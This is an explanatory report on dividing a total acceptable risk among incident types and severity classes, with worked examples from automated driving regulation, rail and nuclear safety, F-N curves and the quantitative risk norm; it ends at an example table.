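# Dividing a Total Acceptable Risk Among Incident Types and Severity Levels

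## What a risk budget is and how rates add

A risk budget is a total acceptable frequency of harm that engineers divide among the sources of that harm. Safety engineers use versions of this method for cars, aircraft, chemical plants and railways. They start with a limit for the whole system, such as a maximum number of deaths per hour of operation, and assign part of it to each kind of accident, each piece of equipment or each company involved. If the parts add up to no more than the total and each source stays within its part, the whole system stays within the total.

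For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has a footnote giving an "indicative" total of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for cars that park themselves but did not change the figure.

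Suppose a company runs 10,000 such cars for 3,000 hours a year each, or 30 million hours in total. The indicative total would allow the fleet to cause three deaths a year. The footnote gives only that total, so the company has to decide how many of the three deaths may come from hitting pedestrians and how many from every other kind of crash.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian. The hazard is the possibility of a collision wherever cars and people share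 a road. It stays latent until a hazardous event occurs, in this case a car failing to slow down properly near a pedestrian. If nothing then brings the situation under control, the pedestrian is harmed.

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) uses "incident" to mean both accidents and unwanted events that injure nobody, such as a car passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h.

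Severity is how bad an outcome is, and engineers usually sort outcomes into a few severity classes. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, uses three: light injury or worse, severe injury or worse, and death. ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so knowing how often an outcome occurs is of little use in judging risk without knowing how severe it is. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and every product has some. A risk budget is a ceiling on residual risk.

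*PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (Calley and Knudsen, 2016), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes frequency from probability. A frequency is a number of events per unit of time and can take any positive value, while a probability has no unit and lies between 0 and 1. People often treat the two as the same, which leads to errors in arithmetic. If events occur at a frequency λ, the probability of at least one in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below about 0.1. In the course's example, 100 reactors run for 40 years, each with a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.4, but the probability of at least one is 0.33.

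An exposure unit is the unit that a frequency is counted against, such as an hour of driving, a flight hour or a reactor-year. The choice of unit matters because a car travelling at half the speed spends twice as many hours on the same road, so the same number of deaths per kilometre becomes half the number per hour.

### Frequencies of separate incident types add

If collisions with pedestrians cause deaths at a rate f₁ per hour, collisions with other vehicles at f₂, and so on through n types, then deaths of all kinds occur at the rate

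f = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Warg and colleagues require that, for every severity class, the total rate across all incident types stay below the limit for that class. They call the full table of limits the quantitative risk norm. The example below shows one way to divide the European figure, using invented shares.

| Incident type | Share (deaths per hour) | Expected deaths a year in 30 million hours |
|---|---|---|
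| Car hits a pedestrian | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 |
| Car collides with another motor vehicle | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 |
| Car hits a cyclist | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3 |
| Anything else | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 |
| Total | 10 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 |

The right-hand column shows averages. If deaths occur one at a time and independently, a fleet running exactly at this total would have no deaths in about one year out of twenty, and six or more in about one year out of twelve.

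The sum is correct only if each death falls into exactly one row. If an analyst enters a death under both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", it counts twice, making the total too high. A gap between the rows is worse, because deaths that fit no row are left out of the total. Warg and colleagues avoid gaps by defining the classification so that every conceivable incident belongs to some type. In the table, the "anything else" row covers incidents that fit no other row.

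All the rows also need the same exposure unit. If the fleet spends a quarter of its driving time in cities, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of city driving adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the rate per hour of all driving. The rows must also measure the same outcome. The European figure is for deaths, and one crash can kill several people, so an incident type with 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per hour and an average of 1.5 deaths per fatal crash uses 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of the total.

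The average rates of different incident types add even when the types are not independent. Fog, for example, can make every kind of collision more likely on the same evening. Probabilities combine differently, because the chance that A or B happens is the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both. Calley and Knudsen give the case of two independent failures with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, where adding them gives 1 but the true answer is 0.76. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the sum is 0.04 and the true answer is 0.0397. Analysts who work with rare events therefore tend to add probabilities anyway and accept a slight overestimate.

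### Along a chain of events, probabilities multiply

Most harm needs a chain of events. Something starts it, and then each barrier, meaning each safeguard between the start and the harm, has to fail:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails, given that the first has failed) × …

Only the first factor is a frequency. Multiplying two frequencies gives a result in "per hour squared", so checking the units can catch this mistake. The words "given that" matter because barriers with a common weakness tend to fail together.

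Werling and colleagues apply the rule to a car in a traffic jam whose lane is partly blocked by a stopped vehicle. (They warn that they chose their numbers for clarity, at some cost in realism.) The situation comes up once in 50 hours of operation, or 0.02 times an hour. If the car does not react, it always hits the obstacle, and one such crash in ten is fatal. With no reaction at all, then, the frequency of fatal injury is

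0.02 per hour × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 per hour,

or one in every 500 hours. A system that missed the obstacle once in 10,000 encounters would bring this down to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That sounds respectable, but it is twice the European total for everything that can go wrong.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find a missing factor from an allowed rate. Werling and colleagues allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ fatal injuries per hour and calculate that the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in two million. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) contains the same calculation for pedestrians. The allowed frequency of impacts divided by the frequency of encountering pedestrians gives the highest acceptable chance of an impact per pedestrian, which is therefore lower on busier streets.

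Some scenarios are so rare that they need no barrier. Werling and colleagues give the example of a tree that falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate 6 × 10⁻⁹ such events per hour, assume that the car does nothing, and put the chance of severe injury at one in ten. The resulting rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour is small enough to accept as it stands, but it still uses up part of the budget.

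Analysts usually need both rules for a real system. In a reactor example from Calley and Knudsen, a disturbance forces a shutdown ten times a year, and the accident sequence occurs if two safety systems then both fail. The first system needs pumps 1 and 2, the second needs pump 3, and both draw on a single tank. There are three ways to lose both systems: the tank fails (probability 10⁻⁵), pumps 1 and 3 fail (10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴), or pumps 2 and 3 fail (also 10⁻⁴). The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each way and adds the three results, which gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. With ten disturbances a year, the accident rate is 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year, or roughly one accident every 480 years.

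### Ways to cut the total

The table above divides the total by incident type, according to what the car hit. There are at least four other ways to divide it, and most industries combine several.

Dividing the budget by severity gives each class of outcome its own limit, with lower limits for worse outcomes. Civil aviation, for example, has numerical targets for failures graded "major" or worse, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). These limits can't always be added to get a total, because severity levels may overlap. In Werling and colleagues, the level "severe or worse" includes deaths. Their made-up statistics have 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, which gives a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at that level. Adding the separate rate for deaths would count the same ten people twice.

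Engineers can also divide the budget by technical component, giving the sensors, the braking system and the software each a target. These targets need not sum to the total. If the failure of any one component is enough to cause harm, the failure rates add. If the components back each other up, the failure probabilities multiply, and each component can fail much more often than the whole system. Werling and colleagues imagine a car with three sensors that miss a pedestrian in about 1, 2 and 3 of every 1,000 encounters. The car brakes when at least two of them detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses the pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters.

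Dividing the budget by exposed group limits the harm to particular people, such as passengers, pedestrians or neighbours of a plant. Calley and Knudsen report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals hold the risk of early death from a reactor accident below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for the average person living within a mile. Without such a limit, a system can meet its total and still be plainly unfair. Warg and colleagues give the example of a system that causes few deaths, but all of them of children, because children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults.

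The last way to divide the total is by responsible organisation. The nuclear goal does this on a very large scale, allotting one industry 0.1% of the risk that people already faced. Americans' yearly chance of accidental death was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the 1980s, and 0.1% of that is the 5 × 10⁻⁷ above. Calley and Knudsen call the 0.1% "a subjective factor". On a smaller scale, a carmaker might divide its total among suppliers and fleet operators. The European Commission requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and service providers about safety management, but these cover processes and do not assign frequencies. For self-parking cars, the manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance.

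The same death can be classified by severity as a fatality, by incident type as a pedestrian collision, by cause as a sensor failure, and by responsibility as a supplier's fault. An analyst can nest one of these classifications inside another, or use two side by side as separate checks, but cannot add a rate from one to a rate from another, because the same death may be counted in both.

### Why anyone divides a total

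The simplest reason to divide a total risk is that engineers can't design a single part from the total. An engineer choosing sensors can't work from "at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour" but can work from "miss at most one blocked lane in two million". Werling and colleagues could compute the limit on missed lanes only because they had first set aside 10⁻⁹ per hour for the scenario. That limit was so strict that they proposed three sensor channels of different kinds, with a vote among them.

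A written total also guards against many small permitted risks adding up to a large one. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, grades each hazard from A to D according to how much protection it needs. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard does not state what level of accepted risk lies behind the grades. Requirements further down the design inherit the grade, and Warg and colleagues note that a single grade A goal can in theory break down into thousands of software elements, each also grade A, without the goal's grade changing. For example, if each of 1,000 elements may fail dangerously once in 10⁸ hours, and any one failure defeats the goal, the goal fails once in 10⁵ hours. Every element meets its limit, but the goal fails a thousand times as often as any one element is allowed to. Warg and colleagues accept that the standard does not intend this,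 since it assumes designs of limited complexity, but they question whether a driverless car is such a design. The UK Ministry of Defence's training material on risk (2019) guards against the problem by telling project committees to choose criteria that let them assess the aggregated risk of the whole system.

Warg and colleagues concede that it might seem controversial for a company to write down how many deaths it may cause. They answer that the existing grades already imply such frequencies, and that leaving them implicit can hide weaknesses like the one with the thousand elements. This seems right as a reason to state a total, but it doesn't show that any particular total is acceptable.

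A common total also lets engineers shift allowable risk between hazard scenarios. Werling and colleagues reserve a provisional share for each scenario at the start of a project and adjust the shares later, when they learn how well the system performs in each. If the car handles blocked lanes better than that scenario's share requires, engineers can move the surplus to a scenario where the sensors perform poorly, without changing the total.

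## Setting the total and the limit for each severity level

A company needs to be able to justify the total acceptable risk it divides. Most totals are based on a comparison with either the harm an existing activity already causes or the risks of ordinary life. British regulators also consider the cost of making the system even safer.

### At least as good as what exists

Rail engineers call the first comparison GAMAB, from the French for "generally at least as good as". An engineer picks an existing system whose risk people accept, measures that risk and makes it the upper limit for the new system. "Generally" means that the new system may be worse in one kind of accident if it makes up for this in others.

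*Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applied GAMAB to self-driving cars on German motorways. The reference was manual driving on the same roads, for which the paper's figures imply about 1.5 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the assumed average speed of 100 km/h. The resulting limit depends largely on the choice of reference. Motorways are among the safest places to drive, and the paper puts the total risk of car travel, on all roads, at least ten times higher.

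In EU law, the European Commission likewise defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The total of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour is one way a manufacturer might quantify this. Where data exist, manufacturers must also take into account how competent and careful drivers perform and what current technology can do.

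### What the European figure leaves out

In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain that the figure counts deaths among all road users involved in an accident, per hour of vehicle operation. They also list several things it does not reflect.

Accident statistics don't isolate careful driving. They mix competent drivers with drunk, tired and reckless ones, and the people involved in fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad drivers account for 5% of driving hours and 40% of deaths. The other drivers then cause 60% of the deaths in 95% of the hours, so their rate is 0.63 of the average, and a total acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷ would become 6.3 × 10⁻⁸. The statistics also don't separate out the crashes that the latest safety technology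 would have prevented. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could make up for both gaps with a stricter threshold, but they don't say how much stricter.

The figure is also an average over the whole transport system, so it does not account for the type of vehicle, the service or the roads. The guidance pairs robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses, and automated valet parking with ordinary parking. A manufacturer could count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, or use injuries, collisions or the energy of impact. These other measures are useful for parking because a car at walking pace can hurt many people before it kills one, which makes a limit on deaths alone a poor measure of safety.

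Where good data are missing, Ciuffo and colleagues allow expert judgement, and the manufacturer must justify the link between the data and the threshold. They add that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice, because the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less readily than other crashes.

The 2026 amendment made fleet size more important. Before it, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission lifted that limit for valet parking, as a first step towards large-scale deployment. If 1,500 vehicles each run for 3,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 0.45 deaths a year. For a fleet a hundred times larger, the same rate would allow 45, because an hourly limit does not cap total deaths.

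### The UN regulation of June 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which runs the main international forum for vehicle rules, adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. A competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one, but the rules don't seem to define it numerically.

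The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January draft contained general duties, such as a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements. The main work left after January concerned data collection, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Gardner and UN News (2026) describe the adopted rules as including audits, evidence from tests, and monitoring after launch, but neither mentions a maximum accident rate. The drafters relied on these methods more than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

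Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves how safe a careful driver is. In a proposal listed under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK wanted each manufacturer to explain how it does this, allowing for national differences. A manufacturer could model a reference driver or specify careful behaviour, so two companies could meet the same rule with different totals. One of the two legal instruments, draft Regulation No. 185, is still in a six-month objection period, which began with a notice from the United Nations (2026) in July.

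### A twentieth of a child's risk of dying

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) provides a basis for setting a risk limit without comparing the system to an existing one. MEM is the yearly death rate at about age ten, when it is lowest in industrial countries. The European rail standard EN 50126 in effect treats MEM as a risk budget with twenty equal shares. It allows one technical system to add at most one share to any person's risk, on the reasoning that people live with several such systems at once.

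Junietz and colleagues use recent German mortality rates to calculate a share of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year, which implies a minimum mortality of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The standard uses rates from the 1980s, which were about four times higher. Updating the rates makes the limit for a train or a car about four times stricter because fewer children die, even if trains and cars have not changed. The assumption that a person is exposed to twenty technical systems is also a convention, applied without counting them.

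### As low as reasonably practicable

The British test, known as ALARP, divides risk into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Below a lower limit, regulators don't normally ask for further reductions. Between the two limits, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set its upper limit at a yearly chance of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, and its lower limit at one in a million for both. Junietz and colleagues cite a textbook by the consultants Risk & Reliability Associates that places the upper limit near the rate of road deaths, about one in 10,000 a year, and the lower limit near the chance of a lightning strike, about one in 10 million.

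Suppose a railway values preventing one death at £2 million, and a safeguard would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over its lifetime, a benefit of £200,000. If the safeguard costs £300,000, the railway would probably still have to install it, because 1.5 times the benefit is not a grossly disproportionate cost. If it costs £5 million, or 25 times the benefit, the railway could refuse. British law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

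A company using GAMAB or MEM can stop reducing risk once the total is within the limit. Under ALARP, meeting the upper limit only makes the system eligible for operation, and the company must still look for affordable improvements.

### The limits side by side

To make the figures easier to compare, the table converts yearly limits into hourly ones and the EU figure into a yearly one. The conversion uses Junietz and colleagues' assumption that a driver covers 4,000 km of motorway a year, which takes 40 hours at 100 km/h.

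| Basis of the limit | Deaths per person per year | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook ALARP upper limit | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GAMAB, German motorways | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EU example | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| MEM, one twentieth | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Textbook ALARP lower limit | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The comparison is rough, since the EU figure includes people outside the car and the motorway figure counts fatal accidents. The three middle rows are within a factor of 2.5 of each other, but only if we assume 40 hours of travel a year. For a passenger who spends 400 hours a year in automated cars, the hourly rate would have to be ten times lower to stay within MEM, while the EU figure would stay the same.

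### Limits for users, bystanders and society

MEM limits individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies. Societal risk concerns how many people an activity kills, and how many at once, whoever they are. If a chemical plant exposes each neighbour to a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁶, the individual risk is the same whether the plant has 10 neighbours or 10,000, but the expected number of deaths is a thousand times higher with 10,000.

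People also accept different risks in different roles. Junietz and colleagues draw on older research on risk acceptance for typical yearly limits of up to 10⁻² for voluntary activities such as extreme sports, 10⁻⁵ at work and 10⁻⁶ for involuntary risks. They suggest dividing these figures by four to reflect today's lower mortality.

For users of automated cars, they add the MEM share to the existing risk of motorway driving, which gives a limit of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year. They argue that users benefit from the technology and can accept some new risk in return. This limit is about 40% above the risk of driving manually, and a car that reached it without making others safer would fail the EU's definition of acceptable risk.

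Junietz and colleagues limit the new risk to bystanders from all automated cars together to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, because bystanders gain little from the cars. The limit for each car falls as their number grows, from 6.25 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre when automated cars make up 1% of traffic to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 10%. They calculate that the bystanders' limit becomes stricter than the users' once Germany has about 1.6 million automated cars. They deliberately leave out any benefit to bystanders from safer driving, because they expect people to discount it until accident statistics make it undeniable.

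For society as a whole, they propose a limit that tightens over time. At first, automated cars would be allowed to raise the motorway accident rate above its predicted trend by one standard deviation, or about 23 fatal accidents a year in Germany. Once all cars are automated, the rate would have to be three standard deviations below the trend. They cite Airbus statistics showing that each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than its predecessors but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. This record makes the same pattern plausible for cars, but it doesn't show whether the early accidents were necessary or whether it is fair to impose them on people who never chose the technology.

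### Stricter limits for worse outcomes

A limit on deaths does not limit injuries, so engineers add limits for the other severity classes. To do this, they must decide how many injuries are as bad as one death. Junietz and colleagues note that no standard method exists and assume that each step up in severity is ten times worse. If the limit for deaths is 10⁻⁷ per hour, keeping the risk constant across classes gives limits of 10⁻⁶ per hour for severe injuries and 10⁻⁵ for light ones.

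The alternative is to convert every injury into a fraction of a death and set a single limit on the sum. British railways have long used such a measure, called "fatalities and weighted injuries". It counts one death as equal to 10 major injuries, 200 of the more serious minor injuries, or 1,000 of the least serious. In a hypothetical year with 10 deaths, 200 major injuries and 4,000 of the more serious minor injuries, the total is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, and deaths make up only a fifth of it.

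A weighted total lets an operator trade one kind of harm for another. The next table applies tenfold weights to two imaginary cars, with rates in units of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Outcome | Separate limit | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (weight 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Severe injuries (weight 0.1) | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Light injuries (weight 0.01) | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Weighted total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

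Both cars meet a weighted limit of 3, but both fail under separate limits. Car A severely injures twice as many people as the limit allows, and car B kills two and a half times as many as the limit allows. The weighted total is useful for choosing between safety measures because it shows which one prevents the most harm for the money. Separate limits protect better against a system that kills too many people but looks good on average because it avoids minor injuries. An organisation can use a weighted total for spending decisions and also set a fixed limit on deaths.

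### Accidents that kill many people

A rate of deaths does not distinguish one accident that kills 100 people from 100 accidents that kill one each. Engineers show the difference with an F-N curve, which plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. The curve is cumulative, like BMW's category of "severe or worse", so it never rises as N increases. Both axes are usually logarithmic because the values span several powers of ten.

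To judge a curve, a regulator draws a limit line and requires the whole curve to stay below it. A common form is

F(N) = C/Nᵃ

where C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and a sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. With C at 10⁻², or one fatal accident in a hundred years, the limits are as follows.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit per year, a = 1 | Limit per year, a = 2 |
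|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 10 or more | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 or more | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 or more | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

At 1,000 deaths, the choice of a is the difference between one accident in 100,000 years and one in 100 million.

If a plant can have only one kind of accident, and it kills exactly N people, a = 1 allows C/N accidents a year. The expected deaths are N × C/N = C a year, whatever the size of the accident. Engineers call this limit risk-neutral. With a = 2, the expected deaths may be only C/N a year. A plant whose accidents each kill 100 people may then cause only a hundredth as many deaths on average as a plant whose accidents each kill one.

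Regulators have used both slopes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is higher than once in 5,000 years. A line with a = 1 through that point has C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 10⁻², as in the table. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants has a = 2 and C = 10⁻³, and applies to accidents that kill 10 or more people. At 100 deaths, its limit is 10⁻⁷ a year, a thousandth of the limit on the British line.

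The curve also gives the average number of deaths a year, which is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, because an accident that kills N people counts once in each of the first N terms. If no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, a system exactly on the line averages 0.075 deaths a year with a = 1 and 0.016 with a = 2.

The same sum shows that a regulator who relies on a limit line alone can reject the safer of two systems. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.02 deaths a year on average. It fails the a = 1 test because the limit at 100 deaths is once in 10,000 years. The system lying exactly on the line passes, although it causes almost four times as many deaths a year on average.

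### Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

Supporters of steeper lines argue that a disaster does harm beyond its death toll. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community, and end public trust in an industry that people need. Public attitudes seem to support this view, but only weakly. Junietz and colleagues report that people accept about ten times less risk from major technologies, such as chemical plants and nuclear power, than from trains and aircraft. They attribute this partly to the number of people one accident could kill, but also to how little control people have and how little personal benefit they see, so the tenfold difference can't be put down to the size of accidents alone.

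Opponents reply that each death is the same loss to the victim and the family. Giving large accidents extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first prevents an accident that would happen once in 10,000 years and kill 100 people, saving 0.01 lives a year on average. The second prevents an accident that would happen once every ten years and kill one person, saving 0.1 lives a year. A regulator who follows the reasoning behind a = 2 weights each accident by N², so the first measure scores 100²/10,000 = 1 and the second scores 0.1. The regulator therefore chooses the first measure, which saves a tenth as many lives as the second.

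The opponents of a steeper line have the better case where the wider damage can be listed and valued separately, because the regulator can then count evacuation or lost power supplies directly without inflating the value of some deaths. Damage such as a collapse of public trust is harder to value separately, and a steeper line may be a crude way to allow for it.

Automated cars complicate the dispute because a crash rarely kills many people, but one software fault can be present in every car in a fleet. Junietz and colleagues name systematic software failures and cyberattacks among the new risks that bystanders would blame on the technology. If one faulty update causes 100 fatal crashes in a day, an analyst could count them as 100 accidents at N = 1 or, because they share a cause, as one accident at N = 100. The hourly death rate is the same either way, but with a = 2 the much stricter limit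 applies only if the crashes count as one accident.

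## Dividing the limits among incident types in automated driving

Once a carmaker has a limit for each severity class, it has to divide each limit among types of incident. The quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues is a method for doing this that turns each type of incident into a requirement. It came out of a Swedish research project that ran from 2017 to 2020, with partners including Volvo Cars and the suppliers Aptiv, Veoneer and Zenuity. One of the project's aims was to find a complete set of safety requirements for an automated vehicle, according to its public report, Warg's *ESPLANADE* (2020).

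Warg and colleagues propose the norm as a replacement for the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, which they consider unsuitable for self-driving cars.

### Why the usual hazard analysis suits driverless cars badly

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a function can go wrong and pair each malfunction with situations in which it could do harm, such as weak brakes with driving fast towards a pedestrian. They rate each pair for severity, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (how well the people involved could still prevent an accident). The three ratings determine the pair's grade, from A to D. The engineers then write safety goals, the top-level requirements for the design, to cover every graded pair. All later work depends on these goals, so the standard requires an argument that they are complete and an independent review of that argument.

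Warg and colleagues have four objections to using this analysis for a driverless car. One is that nobody can show that the list of situations is complete. Engineers can list the relevant situations for an ordinary function such as power steering, because a driver expects only a few things of it, but a driverless car has to deal with whatever happens on its roads. If an analyst describes a situation by ten features, such as the weather and the position of the nearest pedestrian, and allows five values for each, there are nearly ten million possible situations (5¹⁰). Some of the same researchers earlier tried to build the list by alternating between hazard analysis and redesign, but they concede that this did not solve the problem.

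They also object that exposure depends partly on the design. For a car with a driver, engineers can take exposure from statistics on how people drive, since the function under analysis doesn't affect it. A driverless car that slows down beside parked vans will face fewer emergencies than one that doesn't, so engineers can't know its exposure until someone has decided how it drives. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* also notes that exposure to a class of scenarios depends on the driving system.

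The next objection is that a malfunction need not be dangerous if the car detects it. Warg and colleagues imagine a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. A human driver who expects full braking may hit someone, but a driverless car can slow down in advance. Leaving aside reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 12 metres. At 4 m/s² it needs 24 metres, but it can still stop in 12 if it approaches at 35 km/h. A car set to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort will also leave larger gaps and rarely need more than 4 m/s². An analyst who used that rarity to show that weak brakes were acceptable would be relying on a driving style not yet shown to be safe.

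Finally, the analysis uses one exposure figure for all times and places. Snow is common in some months and absent in others, and pedestrians run across some streets far more often than others. A figure chosen for the worst case makes the car too cautious the rest of the time. Warg and colleagues prefer to let the car use current information about where it is.

### From limits to safety goals

The quantitative risk norm starts with outcomes instead of malfunctions. The carmaker defines severity classes and sets a maximum frequency for each. Warg and colleagues illustrate this with six classes, three for injuries and three for what they call quality, meaning incidents that hurt nobody, such as a dented bumper or a manoeuvre that forces another driver to brake hard. The quality classes have higher limits. Including them lets engineers use the same calculations for near misses as for deaths.

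The carmaker then defines incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. Most types combine the kind of object involved with a range of impact speeds or, for near misses, with a distance and a relative speed. Other types cover incidents that the car provokes between other road users, for example by stopping so suddenly that two cars behind it collide. Warg and colleagues expect these to be harder to define. They also suggest treating a crash with three or more parties as several two-party crashes. This works if the limits apply to the number of injured people, but if they apply to the number of crashes, the same crash is counted more than once.

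How finely to divide the incident types depends on whether analysts can estimate the injuries each type leads to and whether engineers can design for it. Separating pedestrian collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would be too fine, but a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it. Collisions with haemophiliacs would be a useless type, however severe the injuries, because no sensor can tell who has haemophilia. A side impact with another car may be worse than a frontal one at the same speed, but it merits a separate type only if the automated car can act on the difference.

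Next, the analyst fills in the contribution table, which gives the fraction of each incident type's occurrences that end in each severity class. An error in one of these fractions changes the result proportionally. *Risk Management Core* gives the example of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin that each have three near misses with pedestrians at crossings a year. If one in 3,000 of these incidents ends in a fatal collision, the fleet has one fatal collision a year, but it would have three if the true fraction were one in 1,000.

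Warg and colleagues expect crash databases and injury research to supply the fractions. Simulation can also help, but serious injuries are so rare that an analyst may need an enormous number of runs to observe enough of them. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, tried a method that finds runs that come fairly close to a crash, generates variations that come closer still, and multiplies the probabilities of these stages. They tested it on a simulated cruise control with emergency braking and a limited view, as other vehicles cut in ahead. The method needed less than a thousandth of the runs used in ordinary repeated simulation to produce comparable injury probabilities. Calculating the fractions this way takes less computation, but they can be no more accurate than the simulated traffic and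 injuries.

The carmaker can now choose a maximum frequency for each incident type. For every severity class j, the choices must satisfy

c₁ⱼf₁ + c₂ⱼf₂ + … + cₙⱼfₙ < Lⱼ

where fₖ is the frequency allowed for incident type k, cₖⱼ is the fraction of its occurrences that end in class j, and Lⱼ is the limit for the class. (Warg and colleagues write each product as a single term, the frequency of type k within class j.) If the sum is too high for any class, the carmaker has to lower the frequency of at least one type that contributes to it.

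Each incident type then becomes one safety goal. For example, one goal is to keep collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, at impact speeds above 0 and below 10 km/h, below f₂ per hour. Because the goal does not prescribe brakes, sensors or situations, engineers can meet it with better sensors, slower driving or a restriction to easier roads.

### An example with invented numbers

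Suppose a carmaker sets limits of 10⁻⁶ light injuries, 3 × 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries and 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. It considers two incident types, pedestrian collisions below 10 km/h and those at 10 km/h or more, and at first allows 10⁻⁶ slow collisions and 10⁻⁷ fast ones per hour. Slow collisions cause light injuries in 70% of cases and moderate injuries in 30%, a split that Warg and colleagues also made up. Fast collisions cause light injuries in 30% of cases, moderate injuries in 62% and deaths in 8%. Each collision injures one person. The table gives the results per billion hours.

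| | Collisions | Light | Moderate | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| 10 km/h or more | 100 | 30 | 62 | 8 |
| Total | 1,100 | 730 | 362 | 8 |
| Limit | | 1,000 | 300 | 10 |

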